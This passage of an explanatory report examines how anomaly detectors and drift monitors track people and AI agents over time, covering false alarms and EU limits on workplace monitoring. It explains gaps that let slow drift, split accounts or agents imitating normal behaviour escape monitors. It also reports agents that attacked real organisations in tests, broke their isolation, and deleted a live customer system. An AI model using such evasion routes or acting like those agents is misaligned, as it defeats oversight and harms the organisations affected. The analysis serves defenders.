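This last stage treats the first five calls as the baseline and then runs a check every three calls. A language model receives summaries of the baseline and the recent calls and rates the drift from 1 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for rejecting the server. It must support its rating with signals from a list of 11, such as contact with a new internet address, a rise in errors, or a request for a password-like key.

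Under its instructions, the model should not treat change alone as malicious. It should give a high rating only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. This is a sensible way to avoid alarms over ordinary updates, but a server that gradually collects more data of a permitted kind might never get a high rating.

Zhou and colleagues enabled this stage for only one of their six sets of attacks. In that set, 16 servers switched to malicious tools after several normal calls. The next table shows how much the comparison over time added to the two earlier stages. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

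| Language model | Attacks caught by the first two stages | Added by comparison over time | Share of the remaining attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 1% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 27% | 86% |
| Kimi K2 | 61% | 18% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 18% | 88% |
| MiniMax M2 | 66% | 18% | 52% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69% | 25% | 80% |

On average, detection rose from 72% when calls were judged separately to 90% with memory across calls. The figures for each model are rough because there were only 16 servers.

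The test covers little slow change, because each run contained at most 15 calls and the servers switched abruptly to malicious behaviour at a random point between the 5th and the 15th call. If the checks follow calls 8, 11 and 14, a server that switches on call 9 can make three malicious calls before the next check. A server that switches on call 5 puts a malicious call into its own baseline.

MCPShield also claims in its summary to avoid false alarms on harmless servers, but the results are mixed. The full system wrongly rejected about 2% of harmless servers with GPT-4o mini, 19% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 29% with Qwen3 235B. The percentages suggest that the test included only about 17 harmless servers, so the rate for Qwen3 is about five wrong rejections per trial.

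### Faster than fixed thresholds?

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) says that monitors of agent behaviour have detected drift faster than fixed thresholds. Its source for this is Shukla's *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025). Shukla's comparison comes from simulated activity, which the review does not mention at that point.

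Shukla's monitor measures how far each metric, such as response time or cost, is from its average over a rolling window, normally of 80 observations. It combines these deviations into five scores, for efficiency, robustness, safety, user trust and economic impact. It raises an alarm if one score departs too far from its moving average, or if the combination of all five is unusual given which scores normally vary together.

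In ten simulated runs, the monitor took an average of 5.6 seconds to detect agents departing from their assigned goal, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. False alarms fell from 4.5% to 0.9%. A monitor with moving averages but no combined test took 9.8 seconds. Much of the gain therefore came from testing several measures together rather than from the moving averages.

Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Shukla states that the monitor was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed thresholds across all kinds of anomaly, but reports a difference of 6.7 seconds for departures from the goal and 7.5 seconds for safety violations. The paper also describes two weeks of records from a real office assistant, in which two people checked 8,400 events for anomalies, but it gives no separate results for them. The "real-world evaluation" in the title therefore adds little evidence of faster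 detection.

A lead of seven seconds matters if an agent is about to delete a database, but not for detecting changes over months. This design is poorly suited to detecting those changes because both its baseline and its alarm threshold shift over time. It measures deviations from a rolling average, then adjusts the threshold to follow those deviations.

Suppose one of the scores were just the daily file count of the user from the earlier examples, who reads half a file more every day. Ignoring random variation, the deviation levels off at about 1.3 standard deviations because the rolling average and the rolling standard deviation both rise. With Shukla's usual settings, the threshold follows the deviation so closely that the gap between them never exceeds about 0.15 standard deviations. The monitor would practically never raise an alarm for this score, however many files the user read.

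*Recursive Governance* tests drift in another simulation, with 100 simulated calls for each agent. The framework issued its strongest warning for all seven agents whose behaviour the simulation had altered, and no warning for the unaltered agents. The alteration was large, though. The altered agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm limit, while the unaltered ones scored about 0.6 to 0.9 times the limit. No agents scored in between, so the test cannot show how small a change the framework would detect.

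The simulation shows how much the results depend on the limit. An earlier method of calculation gave a limit of 0.126 for one group of agents, more than twice the corrected value of about 0.052. With the higher limit, one of the seven altered agents received only a mild warning.

Neither these tests nor the earlier test of MI9 tracked an agent through weeks of gradual change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt came closest by simulating slow sabotage.

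Richard and colleagues suggest a way to test agents that accumulate memories as they work. The company running the agent keeps a frozen copy of the approved version, with the same model, settings and initial memory, and regularly gives it a sample of the live agent's tasks. If only the live agent behaves differently from before, its accumulated memory is a likely cause. If both do, the tasks have probably changed. An ordinary profile doesn't distinguish between these two causes. The test works only if the company can keep running the old model.

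The two copies will also differ by chance, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend first running the agent repeatedly on the same task to measure its normal variation. Testers can find out which memory caused a change by altering the stored memories one at a time while keeping the tools and the task the same. Richard and colleagues also report that few systems check for drift after deployment, so better evidence may take a while to appear.

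### Misuse spread over many requests

When a customer spreads misuse over many requests, the useful profile describes the customer's account, not the agent, because each request may be acceptable on its own and the AI model may answer them all as it normally does.

Richard and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker combined two AI models. Either model alone complied less than 3% of the time, but the attacker obtained unsafe results in 43% of cases by using both. The experiment did not test a detector. However, it shows why even a perfect record of one account may miss part of an attack, since a provider normally sees only the requests to its own models.

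To see how much memory might help, suppose that 2% of an honest customer's requests touch on a sensitive subject, compared with 10% for a customer who is misusing the service. Each customer makes 100 independent requests.

| Detector | Misusers flagged | Honest customers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every sensitive request | Almost 100% | 87% |
| Flags an account after 8 sensitive requests | 79% | 0.09% |

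The detector without memory finds nearly every misuser, but it also flags most honest customers at least once, so its alarms are nearly useless. A provider that counts requests for each account misses about a fifth of the misusers but avoids almost all the false alarms.

These figures are probably too favourable, because honest customers differ from each other. A toxicologist or a security researcher may have good reasons to ask about sensitive subjects in 10% of requests, and would look exactly like the misuser in this example. Comparing customers with their own past would not help much if they had behaved the same way from the first day. Telling such customers apart from misusers requires examining the content of their requests, and a person may need to review these cases.

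Memory for each account also fails if the misuser opens ten accounts and makes ten requests from each. Each account then has one sensitive request on average, and the chance that any of them reaches eight is less than one in 100,000. To combine the evidence, the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together, for instance through a shared payment method. Javed and Paxson's detector similarly pooled evidence from many computers.

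Not every company holds the records it would need. In a study of how outsiders might notice AI systems that have escaped human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, compare what different parties can see:

- When a software vendor builds an agent into its product, each client sees a filtered record of its own use. Only the vendor can see patterns across all clients.
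- Some model providers let business customers turn off the logging of requests and answers altogether, and delete records that already exist. A provider cannot compare this month's requests with last month's if it has kept neither.
- When someone runs a freely available model on their own computer, no outside company has a record of the requests.

Network traffic offers a partial substitute, because agents that use the most capable models have to contact one of a few providers. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called monitoring this traffic the most reliable method available. But plenty of legitimate software contacts the same providers, so traffic volume alone is weak evidence, and it does not reveal what the requests contain.

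### The agent incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked real organisations during security tests. Richard and colleagues treat the disclosures as a sign that testing of advanced AI still lacks a firm engineering basis. The public accounts also give some idea of how long it took to discover the attacks.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that a large group of its own agents had probably been responsible.

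A lack of records doesn't seem to explain the delay. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Investigators could reconstruct this only because much of the activity had left traces.

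Long individual profiles would have helped little here. The messages and files averaged about 58 per agent, which may not look remarkable for any one agent. But the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so even the first message between them was a violation. A simple rule against such messages, applied to the whole group's traffic, could have raised an alarm without any history. The agents' common operator was best placed to apply it.

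Anthropic's case took longer to come to light. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came at least three months after the tests began, but the company may have discovered the breaches weeks earlier and investigated them before publishing.

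Bollinger and colleagues describe an earlier incident, from December 2025, in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine programming task and decided to delete and rebuild the system that customers were using. This caused a 13-hour outage. The agent had permission to make these changes, and no standard security alarm went off.

A profile might have shown that the agent had never deleted such a system before. But to prevent the outage, the detector would have had to stop the agent before the deletion. An alert after 12 to 24 hours, as in Salesforce's pilot, would have been too late. Requiring a person to approve such deletions would have been simpler.

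Companies could learn more from such cases if they recorded them consistently. One cybersecurity specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that incident response teams do not currently note whether an AI system was involved, because it does not affect their immediate work. As a result, nobody can calculate how often agents cause incidents or how long those incidents usually go unnoticed.

### Could a capable agent look normal?

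Bollinger and colleagues interviewed an AI safety researcher who objected to the whole approach because a sufficiently advanced system could behave so much like a legitimate user or agent that a detector would find nothing to flag. Better statistics cannot solve this, since a detector that compares behaviour with a baseline has no evidence when the behaviour matches the baseline.

All three interviewed experts who discussed behavioural signs thought the timing of actions was unreliable, because a system could deliberately work at a human pace or might do so anyway during a long task. One interviewee, a security engineer, said that despite years of attempts to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". In his experience, descriptions of known attacks had worked better.

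The researcher who raised the objection still considered anomaly detection the best available method for previously unseen threats. The experts also expected some AI systems to be detectable because they do far more than a task requires or use very advanced methods for a trivial purpose. These signs would help detect a system that makes no effort to hide, but a system that can imitate normal behaviour could presumably avoid showing them.

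A stronger reply is that an agent that must look normal can use only familiar tools and data, in roughly the usual amounts. In the earlier CUSUM example, a user who takes 2.5 extra files a day goes unnoticed for 142 days on average, but collects only about 355 extra files in that time. The profile slows the theft without preventing it, which gives the company more time to discover it in other ways.

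This reply assumes that the baseline stays fixed and that the harm depends on quantity. In the earlier example of the invoice program, a single false bank account does the damage, so the attacker loses nothing by behaving normally. A detector can catch this only if it examines the content of the action, for instance by comparing the account number with the supplier's earlier invoices. TraceAegis's check of conditions comes closer to this, because it tests whether a familiar action suits the case.

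Bollinger and colleagues published the experts' views, which are not test results, in June 2026, before the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. They recommend exercises in which autonomous agents try to cause harm in a controlled environment. To test this objection, the testers would need to tell the agents their own profiles, have them try to stay within those profiles, and measure how much harm each agent could do before the first alarm.

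## False alarms, investigation time and limits on monitoring people

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, testing a million people finds 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flags 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

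Axelsson then imagined a small computer site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 raises 100 false alarms a day, so at most 2% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags only one in 100,000 and catches every intrusion, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. Missing some intrusions reduces this share much less than raising more false alarms does. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real when the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

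Axelsson took research on operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for his hypothetical site. He acknowledged that his calculation suits brief attacks better than impersonation, because an impostor leaves many more unusual records. Slow misuse also leaves many records. A detector that evaluates each person once a day makes far fewer decisions than one that evaluates every event, but with 10,000 users it still makes 3.65 million decisions a year.

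### How high to set the alarm limit

With the usual settings, k = 0.5 and h = 5, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 931 days for each user and measure, according to SAS. A company that monitors one measure for 10,000 users would get about 11 false alarms a day, or 3,900 a year. If CUSUM caught one employee stealing data that year, that alarm would be one among thousands. Monitoring decreases as well as increases would double the number of false alarms.

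False alarms fall steeply as the limit rises. In the next table, the slow rise is the earlier example of a user who reads half a file more each day, without random variation. The last column gives the average delay when a user permanently reads five more files a day. For the two highest limits, the false alarms and average delays come from a standard approximation that matches SAS's figures for the lower limits to within about 1%.

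| Limit h | False alarms a year | Alarm for the slow rise | Extra files by then | Delay for five extra files a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,900 | Day 24 | 150 | 38 days |
| 6 | 1,400 | Day 26 | 176 | 51 days |
| 11 | 10 | Day 31 | 248 | 148 days |
| 13.3 | 1 | Day 33 | 281 | 209 days |

In theory, the company could raise the alarm limit until it had one false alarm for each real one, and still catch the slow rise only nine days later. The higher limit would hurt detection of small, constant thefts much more.

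In practice, there would be many more false alarms. SigmaXL warns that such figures assume the average and standard deviation are known, which is unlikely in real use. As calculated earlier, about one user in twelve has a baseline at least 2.5 files too low after 30 days of observation. Even with the limit at 13.3, those users alone would cause at least 28 false alarms a year.

Legitimate changes in people's work cause still more false alarms. If 10,000 employees change roles every two years, there are 5,000 role changes a year. If one in five of those leads the employee to read ten more files a day, a fixed baseline would produce about 1,000 alarms a year with any of the limits in the table, most of them within a month or so of the move. An analyst has to check each one against staff records or ask the manager.

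### Requiring two measures to agree

Suppose a test of file counts and a test of login times each flag 1% of honest users a day, or 100 people out of 10,000. If the two measures are independent, only one honest user a day fails both tests on average.

A single test could also produce one false alarm a day, but its limit would have to be 3.7 sd. Someone who is 2 sd above normal on both measures would exceed that limit on 4% of days, while the two looser tests would both flag them on 14%. Requiring both tests to agree therefore helps when misuse affects several habits. If only the file count rises, the two tests agree on just 0.4% of days, so the strict single test is much better.

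Correlation between the tests removes most of the gain. If the second test measures megabytes read instead of login times, and its correlation with the file count is 0.8, the number of honest users flagged by both tests rises from one a day to about 38.

The NIDES score ignores correlations between measures, but Javitz and Valdes suggested adding a second score that would rise when two measures departed from their usual relationship. This would help detect misuse if, for example, a user who normally reads more megabytes on days when they read more files suddenly read a great many megabytes from very few files.

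### From alert to verdict

A detector can also overwhelm investigators by reporting the same anomaly repeatedly. NIDES calculates a score for every log record. Each score reflects the user's recent behaviour, so successive scores are similar and one strange hour could trigger hundreds of alerts. NIDES therefore notifies the security officer only when the alert level changes, and it clears the alert once the score is low enough.

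Javitz and Valdes distinguish two false-alarm rates. The first is the share of an honest user's records that exceed the limit. The second is the chance that an honest user triggers at least one alert during a day. Multiplying this chance by the number of users roughly gives the investigators' workload. NIDES used only the first rate, although the second is more useful for planning staffing.

Suppressing repeated alerts can hide slow misuse. If an analyst dismisses the first alert and the alert level stays the same, the analyst gets no further alerts while the misuse continues. One remedy is to send another alert when the CUSUM total reaches twice the limit h. With h = 5, the file-reading user would trigger the first alert on day 24 and the second on day 30.

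To judge an alert, an analyst needs to see which measure changed, by how much and since when, and whether it also changed for the person's colleagues. The analyst also needs the original log entries, because a profile can show that someone's use of files has changed but not what they did at a particular time.

For alerts about AI agents, the log entries also need the user, agent and task labels discussed earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, cites a security chief's example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it.

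The investigators' verdict should determine whether the detector resets the baseline, leaves some days out of it or restores an older copy. If they wrongly judge a theft harmless, a reset makes the theft part of the baseline, and the detector may then treat similar activity as normal. This is another reason to keep a copy of the old baseline.

Analysts' verdicts on alerts are also poor training data. With 3,900 false alarms for every real one, an analyst who dismisses every alert as false without reading it is right 99.97% of the time, and a model trained on those verdicts could match that accuracy by never raising an alarm. Misuse that the detector missed gets no verdict and may enter the training data as normal behaviour.

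Acting on every alert takes a lot of investigation time, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for this problem. When misuse is slow, waiting for more evidence often does little harm, as the table of alarm limits shows.

### How long investigations take

Most figures on investigation time come from vendors. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural detection, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*. Just over half said they needed at least four hours to resolve an anomaly after detecting it.

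At four hours each, 3,900 false alarms would take 15,600 hours a year, enough work for about nine full-time analysts. This estimate is probably too high, because the survey's four-hour figure includes repairing damage, which a false alarm does not cause, and may include time spent waiting. If an analyst can dismiss each false alarm in 20 minutes, the total falls to 1,300 hours, less than one person's working year.

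The survey's answers about AI agents are hard to reconcile. Pogorelec reports that nearly half of respondents rated their organisations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. About 72% felt better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as agents and service accounts, than from people. Yet only about half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Respondents were judging their own preparedness, and Abnormal AI did not test their detectors.

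A survey by ExtraHop, another security vendor, has a similar problem, because its shares of analysts' time add up to more than a full day. ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* reports that analysts spend 68% of their day sorting alerts and gathering data by hand, and 44% on proactive work.

Trellix, also a vendor, surveyed 600 chief information security officers. They said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Seven hours cannot be typical of slow misuse, since a third of the insider cases known to CERT took a month or longer to develop. The survey figures also exclude incidents that respondents never discovered. Privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the barrier to detection that respondents named most often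 (46%).

### A ruling on a year of browsing logs

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a lawful purpose for collecting data about staff. They may collect only what that purpose requires, and must delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer justifies keeping them. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, so employers and regulators can disagree about how much history a detector needs.

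Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025) is a decision by Italy's data protection authority against the Lombardy Region, which kept its employees' web-browsing logs for 365 days. The region argued, much as vendors do when they defend long memory, that many attacks consist of small actions, such as connections at odd hours, that can be recognised as an attack only when analysed together over a long period. Some attacks last for months or years.

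The region had also divided the data among three suppliers. One held the browsing logs with each computer's network address, another could match that address to a machine, and the third knew which employee used the machine. No supplier alone could link the browsing logs to an employee. The region said it would combine the records only at a court's request or after a serious security alarm, and that no alarm in the previous 12 months had required this.

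The Garante accepted network security as a legitimate purpose and welcomed these precautions, but found the system disproportionate. The region could identify employees with its suppliers' help, and browsing records can reveal a person's private life. The region had also started collecting the data without first assessing the privacy risks or reaching the union agreement that Italian law requires for tools that can monitor staff remotely.

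The Garante ordered the region to delete browsing logs after 90 days or make them anonymous, and to encrypt the names of the employees assigned to each machine. After a security alarm, the region must normally examine whole departments first and check individual workstations only if that fails. The fine for the browsing logs was €25,000. The total fine, which also covered violations involving email and helpdesk data, was €50,000, according to the law firm Freshfields. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, thinks a private company would have faced a considerably higher fine.

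The 90 days are not a general limit for every employer or kind of data. The Garante normally allows employers to keep email metadata, such as senders, recipients and times, for up to 21 days without a union agreement. Employers must also tell staff what they keep. The law firm Portolano Cavallo describes a case from March 2026 in which ITAS Mutua had kept browsing logs for twelve months without disclosing it.

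The EU AI Act adds duties for some detectors because it classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. A product that gives every employee a risk score probably falls into this class, but a simple CUSUM with a fixed formula may not count as an AI system. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, assign people to oversee it, and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

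### Long memory with less data

A detector can track behaviour over a long period without keeping all the logs. CUSUM needs only the normal average, the standard deviation and the running total to catch the file-reading user. The company could delete each day's log after 90 days and keep these three numbers.

This would also preserve most of the evidence. If the number of files a user reads per day rises by 0.05 each day, CUSUM with h = 5 and a fixed baseline raises the alarm on day 145. By then the logs from the first 55 days no longer exist, but they covered only 77 of the roughly 530 extra files. Other measures need more detailed stored data. For example, to recognise a user's first visit to a server in six months, the detector must store which servers the user has visited.

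A small profile is still personal data if the company can link it to an employee. The Garante refused to treat the region's divided logs as anonymous for this reason, though it did not rule on behavioural profiles. A company would therefore have to justify keeping even a profile of three numbers for longer than it keeps its logs. That should be easier for a daily file count than for a list of websites, which might reveal an illness or union membership.

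The rule about examining departments first is harder to reconcile with individual profiles, because a detector that keeps such profiles examines individuals from the start. Department averages are a poor substitute, because they hardly move when one person's count rises. If reading 30 extra files puts someone in a department of 20 at 3 standard deviations above normal, the department's average is only 0.7 standard deviations above its normal level.

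### People with irregular work

Monitoring can affect some employees much more than others. Pogorelec cites a healthcare security leader who described authorised users who log in several times over three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A detector that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag these users when they come back to do legitimate work. Even Microsoft Sentinel's 180-day baselines would contain nothing about someone who returns after 200 days, so that person's usual actions would look new.

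Varied workloads cause a similar problem. Suppose a company assumes that everyone's daily file count has a standard deviation of 10 and sets the alarm at 30 files above each person's average. An employee whose standard deviation is 10 triggers a false alarm about once every three years, assuming 220 working days a year. For a colleague whose standard deviation is 15, perhaps because she covers for others at short notice, the same limit is 2 standard deviations above average. She triggers about five false alarms a year, and each one may lead an investigator to look through her activity.

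Using her own standard deviation would make her false alarms as rare as everyone else's, but it would raise her limit to 45 files above average. A thief with her password could then take more files without raising an alarm. The detector cannot reliably estimate a standard deviation for someone who logs in only a few times a year, so fixed rules or requiring approval for sensitive actions may work better.

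A single false-alarm rate for the whole company hides these differences. An employer can check for them by comparing the rates for full-time, part-time and on-call staff, and for people returning from leave. It should also not treat an alarm as evidence of wrongdoing until someone has investigated it, because with 3,900 false alarms for every real one, an employee who triggers an alarm is almost certainly innocent.
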